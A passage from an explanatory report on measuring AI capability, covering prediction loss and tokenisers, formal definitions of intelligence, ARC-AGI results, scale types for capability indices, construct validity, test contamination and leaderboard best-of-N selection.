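One explanation for the bend is that AI has begun to speed up the research. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) objects that METR left out another. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around the time of the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to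 automation. If the bend mainly reflects delayed results arriving together, extending the new line into 2027 would exaggerate future progress, but the models' ranking by loss would stay the same.

### Different tokenisers and different text

Two losses are comparable only if both models read the same text in the same pieces. Suppose Model A's tokeniser cuts a text of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens and Model B's cuts it into 200. Model A has a loss of 0.80 per token and Model B 0.90, so Model A looks better. But Model A's total is 250 × 0.80 = 200 nats and Model B's is 200 × 0.90 = 180, so Model B predicted the text better. Dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens solves the problem:

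bits per byte = loss × tokens / (bytes × ln 2).

This gives 0.29 for Model A and 0.26 for Model B.

The same issue may affect OpenAI's own curve. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi passes on a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokeniser's vocabulary is about twice as large, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o and its successors would look slightly worse than they are, and part of the long plateau would be an artefact of the tokeniser change.

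Microsoft avoided the problem when it responded to OpenAI's figures, because its MAI-2 Base model uses OpenAI's tokeniser and OpenAI let Microsoft use the held-out code. The result was 0.819, which Microsoft considers about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Few companies will get such access to a rival's private code, as Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, acknowledged when he called for other test sets and for results in bits per byte.

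Measuring loss in bits per byte doesn't correct for the choice of text. OpenAI left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off its curve because their training data make code a poor test of their general ability. A newer model could likewise gain on this test by training on more code that resembles OpenAI's. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models and compared their losses on separate kinds of text. The gaps between these losses changed in different ways as the models grew, even though the loss on a mixed test set followed a clean trend. A single loss figure therefore has much the same weakness as a single benchmark average, because both depend on the mixture someone chose.

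A low perplexity score also does not prove that a model is accurate, according to Google DeepMind researchers cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If most people who write about a subject repeat the same mistake, a model lowers its loss by predicting that mistake.

Loss also has a lower limit that no model can beat, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The loss is the entropy of the text, which measures this unpredictability, plus the model's avoidable error. A fall in loss from 0.8 to 0.7 would halve the avoidable error if the entropy of OpenAI's code were 0.6, but would remove only a sixth of it if the entropy were 0.2. Pachocki concedes that nobody knows the true value.

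### Training that leaves the loss unchanged

The most serious objection concerns what happens after pre-training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. The pre-training loss is a property of the base model, so it can't register any of this. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after its pre-training. But Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, also published figures that show how much it misses. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives these values, with capability measured on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

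| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points on the index, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third on the index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Epoch AI's own values for o1 and o3 are about 143 and 147, so Anthropic's version of the index isn't the reason for the pattern.

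These models show that the equal-loss rule fails for finished systems, which are what people use. This doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, who compared base models. Progress was fast during the plateau. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning.

The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index changed slope. A METR research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, offers a possible reason. Models differ in how well they predict and in how well they use a long answer, for example by working through a problem in steps. If OpenAI mainly improved the use of long answers until 2025 and then mainly improved prediction, an index that reflects both could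 rise in a straight line throughout. This is a hypothesis, and METR labels such notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

Pachocki accepts that step-by-step reasoning greatly raises capability without lowering the loss. He could still defend loss as a measure of competence by saying that the base model already had the ability and reinforcement learning only elicited it. On that view, GPT-4o and o3 had the same underlying competence, and GPT-4o only lacked the training to elicit it. But this defence makes competence depend on the best training that anyone might later devise, which nobody can observe today.

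It also predicts that base models with equal losses should end up about equal after the same further training. But *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) describes home-made models that predict a test text better than OpenAI's smallest GPT-2, yet follow instructions worse after the same fine-tuning. Thomas suspected that the amount of training data was the cause, because OpenAI had trained its model on far more text than is theoretically optimal for its size. These are one person's tests of models that are tiny by current standards, so they show only that the prediction can fail.

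Loss is best suited to comparing base models from one developer on the same text. It measures only one of the factors that determine a finished system's competence.

### Universal intelligence

Some researchers think that competence at particular tasks is the wrong thing to measure in the first place, because intelligence lies in coping with tasks that are new. The best-known formal definition of this kind comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and write it as

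Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

Here π is the agent, which chooses the actions, and E is the set of all computable environments that give a limited total reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million. Each simple environment counts for more, but complex ones are far more numerous, and an agent with a fixed routine will fail in most of them. To score well, an agent has to work out from experience which environment it is in.

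Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for an environment and there are infinitely many environments. The weights also depend on the programming language, so an unusual choice of language can give an incompetent agent a high score. The definition is still useful for describing what a fully general measure would cover. It doesn't depend on how the agent was built, so in that respect it measures competence, across every possible task.

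### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to exactly that omission. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task shows little about intelligence because developers can buy it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. A chess program that searches millions of positions has great skill and can't learn draughts. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In slightly simplified notation,

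intelligence = average over tasks T of [ w_T × θ_T × Σ q_C × G / (B + X) ], summed over curricula C.

A curriculum is a course of training that brings the system up to the required skill θ_T on task T. Its probability is q_C, and w_T is the value that the person measuring places on the task. The other three terms are shares of the information in the shortest program that solves the task well enough:

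- G, the generalisation difficulty, is the share that the best short solution to the training examples doesn't already contain. It is zero if the test only repeats the training.
- B is the share that was built into the system before it started.
- X, for experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives during training.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with G = 0.5. Both need X = 0.4, but the first starts with B = 0.1 and the second with B = 0.6. Their ratios are 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1 and 0.5/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5. The first system scores twice as high on Chollet's measure, although both are equally skilled at the task.

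These quantities also depend on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, as a practical substitute. Each of its puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only knowledge that young children have, such as what an object is and how to count, which keeps B low and similar for everyone. The test puzzles are secret and each has its own rule, which is meant to limit relevant experience to the few examples shown.

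### ARC-AGI results and their cost

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, publishes the cost per puzzle next to the score:

| System and date of result | Version | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 preview, high compute, December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | about $4,500 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 54.2% | $15.72 |
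| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% | $13.62 |

AI systems scored poorly on the first version of ARC-AGI for about five years, and then the cost of scoring near 90% fell almost 400-fold in a single year. The second version, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles, though at least two people had solved each one within two attempts. Reasoning models scored below 10% on it at release, and less than a year later one passed 80%.

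ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. People could finish all of the games, while the leading models of that month scored below 1%. Several generations of models have come out since, and models quickly came to do well on the second version, so there is good reason not to treat the launch score as a lasting limit.

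None of these scores measures Chollet's ratio. The first two versions report the share of puzzles solved, and the dollar figure covers running the system, not training it on trillions of tokens beforehand. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on most of the public practice puzzles, and the score doesn't adjust for that relevant experience. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer, because each action in a game is a piece of experience and wasted actions lower the score, but it still doesn't account for what the system learned before the game began.

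### Efficiency and competence

Chollet designed his measure to depend on training inputs. Two systems that answer every question identically can differ in intelligence as he defines it, only because one needed more data. The measure therefore can't assess competence independently of a system's origins, and outsiders couldn't estimate it for closed models, since developers rarely disclose what the training data contained.

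The ratio of skill to training data therefore measures something other than competence. A law firm that needs contracts translated has no reason to care how many books were in its system's training data. Learning efficiency matters more to someone who wants to know how the system will handle a language with very few written texts, where developers can't improve its skill by adding data. But even that person doesn't need the ratio, because they can give the system a grammar and a short word list for a language absent from its training data and score its translations. This is an ordinary test of competence at learning.

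## What arithmetic a capability score allows

People subtract one model's score on these measures from another's to judge the size of an advance, or divide the two to work out how many times better the newer model is. Whether the result is meaningful depends on the kind of scale the scores are on.

### Order, equal steps and a true zero

In the 1940s the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. An *ordinal scale* gives only the order of things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10. The step from 3 to 4 need not be as large as the step from 8 to 9. Any other ten increasing numbers would hold the same information.

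An *interval scale* also has equal steps. Warming from 10°C to 20°C is the same change as warming from 20°C to 30°C. But its zero is arbitrary, so 60°C is not twice as hot as 30°C. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 140° and 86°, and the ratio drops from 2 to 1.6. A *ratio scale*, such as kilograms or kelvins, has equal steps and a true zero. A 60-kilogram load is twice as heavy as a 30-kilogram one, whether measured in kilograms or pounds.

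Common claims about AI need different scales:

| Claim | Scale needed | Changes to the numbers that leave the claim intact |
|---|---|---|
| "Model B is better than Model A" | Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order |
| "Progress sped up" | Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant |
| "Model B is twice as capable as Model A" | Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number |

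### The argument that no good scale exists

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody has a scale of AI competence that supports the last two claims. His argument runs as follows:

1. Claims about the speed of progress need a scale on which every step is the same gain in competence. Claims about multiples also need a true zero.
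2. Two links connect a score to competence. One runs from the score to whatever the test measures, the other from there to the competence that people care about.
3. A ranking can be right even if both links are loose. The size of a difference carries over only if both are almost as strict as physical laws.
4. No current measure of AI has two links that strict.

It follows that the measures can rank systems but can't say how far apart they are.

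Sprinting meets Lewis's standard because a stopwatch is accurate and speed is what people mean by "fast", so someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional. A stopwatch measures a footballer's speed just as accurately, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

Most AI measures resemble the footballer's sprint time, which is exact but doesn't measure overall ability on the same scale. A benchmark percentage is on a ratio scale if it is read only as a count of correct answers, since 20% is twice as many as 10%. But a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets 4. The value of a point also depends on the job. For an autopilot, nearly all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent of reliability, whereas a system that made a scientific breakthrough in 1% of its attempts would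 be extraordinary. Prediction loss is also exact, but that only makes it a precise measure of prediction and doesn't establish how prediction relates to competence.

### Where a fitted index gets its intervals

Equal distances on an index such as Epoch AI's have a definite meaning only because the index uses an S-shaped logistic curve to convert scores into capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.4 units of capability and a rise from 88% to 98% as 1.9 units. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, on which those two rises are equal. It fitted the scores just as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve, so the logistic curve was not the only reasonable choice.

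The choice matters less than this example suggests, because the two curves are similar in the middle, where scores are most informative. Lewis, who considers it a minor issue, found that the Epoch index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart that discarded the intervals would look much the same. But ranks are unsuitable for measuring the speed of progress, because they depend on how many models are released. Releasing one greatly improved model would raise the top rank by one, while reaching the same model through a hundred small releases would raise it by a hundred.

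The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a stricter model in which all items have the same slope. One extra unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7 on every item, easy or hard. Wright's *S. S. Stevens Revisited* presents Rasch's method as a way to turn qualitative observations into an interval scale.

AI benchmarks don't meet Rasch's condition. Ten points on the Epoch index multiply the odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI, because their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Lewis is right that a point therefore has no fixed value in terms of odds. But on both benchmarks, a ten-point step adds exactly twice as much to the logarithm of the odds as a five-point step. Intervals on the index can therefore still be compared despite the unequal slopes, as long as every benchmark follows the logistic curve.

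Mokken models drop that assumption. They require only that a more capable system is at least as likely to succeed on each item, and they let each item's curve have its own shape. This is more plausible for AI benchmarks. But stretching any part of the scale would fit the data equally well, so a Mokken model recovers only the order of the systems, not the distances between them.

The psychologist Joel Michell had already argued that psychometricians assume abilities come in equal units because their models need it, without testing whether it is true. As Lewis explains, Michell also pointed out that a test with no inconsistent answers would lose its interval scale, because the distances in Rasch's model come entirely from inconsistency. If everyone above a certain ability passed an item and everyone below it failed, ten such items would sort people into eleven groups, but no result could show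 how far apart the groups were.

It would be strange if better instruments made a measurement worse. Lewis thinks this objection may have an answer, because perfect items also yield less information than items on which the chance of success rises gradually with ability. That answer works only if inconsistent performance is part of having a given level of ability and not just noise in the test.

This problem also arises in school testing. To follow children over many years, testers link exams for different ages into one scale, much as Epoch AI links benchmarks. The children's progress seems to speed up or slow down depending on the method used, and little evidence shows which method is right. A test for people may have hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers, while the Epoch index uses a few dozen benchmarks and about 200 models.

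### One series, two pictures

Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts a capability C on their scale into METR's 50% time horizon:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 C − 4.58).

If one starts at GPT-4's value of 1.60 and adds the 0.55 units that leading models gained each year, the formula gives:

| Years after GPT-4 | Capability | Gain in the year | Implied time horizon | Gain in the year |
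|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | – | 4 minutes | – |
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.55 | 29 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 0.55 | 218 minutes | 189 minutes |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.55 | 1,657 minutes | 1,439 minutes |

Progress is steady when measured in capability units but accelerates rapidly when measured in minutes, although each column can be calculated from the other. Both columns put the models in the same order, so we can't use data that reveal only the order to choose between the two units.

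Lewis uses two real models to argue against treating minutes as units of competence. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had one of 719. Measured in minutes, this one update added 426, more than the 293 gained from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in logarithms, it added log₂(719/293), or about 1.3 doublings, compared with roughly 13 between GPT-2 (with a horizon of about two seconds) and Opus 4.5. The logarithmic measure also agrees with the Epoch index, on which Epoch AI puts the two models at 150 and 155, or about one doubling apart by the usual rule of thumb.

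Lewis concedes that the example may be unfair. Opus 4.6 was above the trend, its confidence interval is very wide, and on 80% horizons the update is only 40% as large as all previous progress combined. But steady exponential growth always produces this result. If horizons double every six months, the most recent seven months add more minutes than all of earlier history.

He attributes the exponential to the time people need, which seems to multiply as a task gets harder. An adult who knows the times tables beats a child at 7 × 8 by seconds, but might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer far sooner. If each step in difficulty multiplies human time by the same factor, steady gains in a system's ability will produce exponential growth in its horizon.

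This is plausible, and studies of how long people take to answer test questions also suggest it. But it doesn't prove that the logarithm is the correct scale. Lewis concedes that working time itself could be the real measure of competence, and that people's intuitions could be compressed, as their perception of brightness and loudness is.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The choice of scale matters in a dispute over whether AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores on its index. The fit was best with the bend in April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. METR's time horizons bent upwards in the same year. Ho and colleagues found a 1.95-fold speed-up in their own data, also starting in April 2024, but their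 method reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations in which nothing had sped up.

Lewis suspects that new benchmarks created at least part of the acceleration. Benchmark makers look for tasks that separate the current models, so the benchmarks change along with the models.

This can distort the trend if, for example, the estimated slope is wrong. Suppose the best score on a new benchmark rises from 27% to 73% in a year. If the slope is 0.2 per index point, the formula gives a gain of 10 points. If the slope is 0.4, the gain is 5. Estimating the slope at half its true value would therefore double the apparent progress. The fit estimates slopes from the data, but it can distinguish a steep benchmark from fast progress only by assuming that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape.

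A change in content could have a similar effect. Many of the benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models that appeared in September 2024. Adding these benchmarks shifts the index towards those skills, so the scores of models that are good at them rise faster than they would have on the old mix of benchmarks.

Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, on average. The ratio rises to about 2 without the fit's penalty on steep slopes. He sees the same pattern in METR's suite, which combines very short tasks with longer ones. Scores began to rise faster at about 25%, roughly where the short tasks run out. Longer tasks probably separate models more sharply because every step has to succeed. Raising a system's success rate on each step from 95% to 98% raises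 its success rate on a 20-step task from 36% to 67%.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. New benchmarks could be steeper without causing distortion if the fit handles them correctly. Older benchmarks may also look shallow only because most recent models score near the maximum on them.

In April 2026, Epoch AI again tested whether progress had accelerated, using four measures. Epoch's own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a separate mathematics index all accelerated, but an index based on WeirdML did not. Epoch repeated the analysis with values interpolated for every day, so that more frequent releases would not be mistaken for faster progress. Two separate lines described the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models.

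These checks address release frequency but not content, because the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Ho and colleagues found nearly the same overall rate of progress after dropping benchmarks at random, but this does not settle the matter, because a random selection of benchmarks still drifts towards reasoning.

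The WeirdML result fits both accounts. Lewis points to its shallow slope, while Epoch AI notes that models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that developers have not trained for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

The best evidence of a real improvement comes from comparing models of the same date. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7 on the index, while the best model without such reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. Stretching the scale could change the size of that gap but not which model is ahead, though o1 could be ahead because the index is weighted towards reasoning tests. It is therefore fairly safe to say that reasoning models brought a sudden improvement at the kinds of tasks in these benchmarks, but much less safe to say that general competence has since been growing about twice as fast.

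### Units that mean something

A defender of these scales can reply that some of their units are real. In the Bradley–Terry model behind chess ratings, each player has a strength with a true zero, and doubling it doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. Doubling a player's strength adds about 120 points on the standard Elo scale, whatever the starting rating. Lewis accepts the point for games, where being good and winning are almost the same thing.

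Outside games, the odds also depend on who is judging. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences as small as 1% will choose her almost every time, while one who notices only differences of 50% or more will choose almost at random. A rating based on hiring decisions would put Alice far ahead in the first case and roughly level with Bob in the second, although neither person's productivity had changed.

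Working time is also a real unit. 719 minutes is 2.45 times 293 minutes, so a manager who wants to know how long a task a system can complete can use the horizon directly. The horizon can mislead when it is used as a measure of general competence or usefulness. Lewis notes that horizons grew from about one hour to five in 2025 and early 2026, while METR's studies put the effect of AI on programmers' productivity somewhere between −20% and +20%.

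Epoch AI makes a more modest case for its own scale. It says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the index and that a change in the trend's slope indicates faster or slower progress, though other things people care about need not rise in a straight line with the index. If the logistic assumption holds, the claim about slope is correct, because a doubled slope remains doubled whatever zero and unit are chosen. But the word "impressive" invites a comparison between scores and human judgement, and the two have differed at least once. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but many people had been more impressed by the earlier jump. The team suggested that its data on older models were too sparse, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later jump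 feel smaller.

Predicting outside results is a better test. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of METR's models to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. A badly warped scale would have produced a curve. However, Lewis suspects that the two measures share a distortion, in which case they would agree with each other anyway.

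Economic results are more independent. Lewis considers money the least bad measure because it records what people think an improvement is worth, and *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* also recommends data on usage and willingness to pay. Such data arrive late and depend on many things besides competence. Extrapolating a trend can also be unsafe even when it is measured in a real unit. One reader of Lewis's essay calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its current rate, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

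Measuring temperature once posed a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so thermometers made with them don't give quite the same readings. Scientists needed a long series of improvements in theory and instruments to arrive at a scale that depended on neither liquid. Their thermometers already gave nearly the same readings, which made their task easier than that of AI researchers, who have to choose between a straight line and an exponential.

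### Comparisons that survive

A ranking of two models is reliable when the gap between their scores is larger than the uncertainty. On the Epoch index, the 90% interval is 148.0 to 152.7 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 153.3 to 156.6 for Opus 4.6. The intervals don't overlap, so Opus 4.6 is almost certainly better at what the index measures.

A capability score can also be used to measure time lags, because these depend only on the models' ranking and release dates. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026. In Epoch AI's data, the first model with a higher score was GPT-5.4 Pro, released about four months earlier. Stretching the index would change both scores but not the four-month lag. The same reasoning applies to how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier one. A tenfold reduction in compute is a true ratio, but it does not mean the model is ten times as capable.

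Some differences can also be compared without equal units. If Model B lies between Models A and C, the advance from A to C must be larger than the advance from A to B. When gaps don't overlap, rough judgement still works in extreme cases. Lewis gives the example that the United States and North Korea plainly differ more in democracy than Iceland and the United States do, although nobody has a unit of democracy.

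A claim that progress sped up should include the scale, as in "the top score on the Epoch index rose about twice as fast after April 2024". The claim is more convincing if it also holds on measures built from different kinds of tasks. No current measure supports the claim that one model is "twice as capable" as another. A future model that scored 300 on the Epoch index would have twice GPT-5's score of 150, but that ratio depends on Epoch AI's arbitrary choice of zero point.

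## Whether a score reflects the competence it names

Scores from a well-constructed scale can still mislead if the test measures the wrong thing. Mathematical word problems, for example, may partly measure how well a model reads, or whether it has seen the answers before. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

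### Construct validity in psychology

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined a construct as an attribute, such as anxiety, that researchers assume people have and that shows in their test results. Some tests don't need a construct. An employer who only wants to predict job performance can check whether applicants' test scores correlate with their later performance at work. Construct validity matters when no single outcome or set of tasks fully defines the quality being measured, as with anxiety, reasoning or general capability.

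Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety, but it may also measure academic ambition. To decide, researchers look for evidence that can distinguish the two explanations. In the example, the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with career aims or social class, a pattern that fits anxiety but not ambition. Agreement with measures of the same thing is called convergent validity, and a lack of correlation with measures of other things is called discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks.

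A test score's correlation with a related variable can also be too high. Makers of intelligence tests first chose items that older children answer better than younger ones, but Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an item that correlated 0.95 with age, because children of the same age differ in intelligence. Similarly, a measure of AI competence should rise with release date, but one that followed release date almost perfectly would miss the large differences between models of the same year.

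### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 specialists then kept 445 and answered the same questions about each.

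| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they measured | 78% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Chose at least some items because they were easy to obtain | 39% |
| Reported uncertainty or ran a statistical test | 16% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53% |

Almost half of the definitions concerned qualities that researchers disagree about, such as harmlessness. The standard of evidence was also low, since a benchmark's makers only had to suggest that their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are rough because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

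Without error estimates, a difference between scores can look more certain than it is. On the 40 hard physics questions in the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% and GPT-6 Astra 72%. The standard error of a 61% score on 40 questions can be as large as √(0.61 × 0.39 / 40), or 7.7 percentage points. Artificial Analysis repeats each question five times, but this doesn't remove the error that comes from having only 40 questions. The 11-point lead may therefore be due in large part to which questions the test contains, although comparing the two models question by question would give a more precise estimate of the difference.

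Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems:

| Recommendation | Result for GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Clear definition, but no separate results for reading and logic |
| Measure only that ability | Slips in arithmetic also cost points; the makers gave their own model a calculator but didn't build one into the benchmark |
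| Choose representative items | Varied problems, but no reworded versions |
| Explain the limits of reused data | Not needed, because the makers wrote new problems |
| Prepare for leaked items | No private items; models later did worse on similar new problems |
| Use statistics | Several runs, with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | Not done |
| Justify the test's validity | Comparison with other problem sets, but no account of how school problems relate to reasoning in general |

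They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics. Citing it as a test of logical reasoning is harder to justify. Claims about mathematical ability can also be too broad. The AIME contest doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle, and a model that does well on them may still fail with larger ones.

### Test items in the training data

Developers can accidentally include test items in training data because they collect much of their text from the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. The data may contain the benchmark's own files, translations of them, blog posts that explain the solutions, or practice questions modelled on the test. Some developers add the items on purpose.

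Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured the effect of contamination on scores by comparing results on original questions and on paraphrases, where memorised answers help less. They first checked the method on small Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. This training raised accuracy on the originals by an average of 19 percentage points relative to the paraphrases. Training on legitimate practice questions made almost no difference.

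Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 public models from 2023 and 2024 on each version of the questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Leaks that help every model about equally raise all the scores without changing the order. A leaderboard can therefore still help people choose between models, even though its scores may overstate the share of school problems a model can solve. But the ranking can mislead if a developer cheats. When Xiao and Cheng added the deliberately contaminated models to the GSM8K ranking, one of them dropped 17 places on the paraphrased questions.

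Altered items have weaknesses too. A model that has trained on the paraphrases passes the check, and only newly written questions exposed such models. Paraphrasing can also make a question harder. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, so the comparison needs a clean model as a baseline.

Private test sets avoid both problems for a while. But *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted-access benchmarks can reach training data indirectly, for instance when a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. Testing a closed model also usually requires sending the questions to the developer's servers. Testers therefore need to replace private questions from time to time.

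### Training aimed at the test

A developer can raise a model's test score by training it on the same kind of question, even without using any questions from the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe such training in their reports. With the same training compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

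The team then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing them on MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems before testing them on GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to a statistically insignificant half a point on both tests.

Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because the lead depended on the format of the questions. Two other benchmarks are usually scored by checking which possible answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no clear advantage under that procedure. When the team presented the same questions as multiple choice, with all four answers listed, the newer models had a large advantage, because they had become better at multiple-choice tests.

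Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this training as cheating, and it does make a model better at the task. But a higher score gained this way isn't evidence of greater knowledge or better reasoning. If newer models need less compute to reach a given MMLU score partly because they know the format, estimates of algorithmic progress based on those scores will overstate how much training methods have improved.

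Giving all models the same extra training is a good remedy, but testers can do this only with models they can train. The resulting scores measure how good the models could become at the task. The score from before the extra training is more useful to a buyer who will use a model as it is.

### Choosing the best of several results

The Arena leaderboard, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the leaderboard let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

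Choosing the best result inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good, because the winner is usually one that was lucky with its votes. To demonstrate this, the team submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average be rated about 21 points too high. That is roughly the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models on the leaderboard in March 2026, though ratings based on more votes would vary less.

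Real versions of a model differ in quality, so selecting among them by score favors better versions as well as lucky ones. Two versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests scored 1,097 and 1,059. But this quality may be specific to the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test closely resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

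Many members of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Their main remedies are sensible regardless of that affiliation. The organisers should publish every result, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once. Rating the chosen version again on fresh votes would also remove the part of its lead that came from luck.

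### Faulty answer keys

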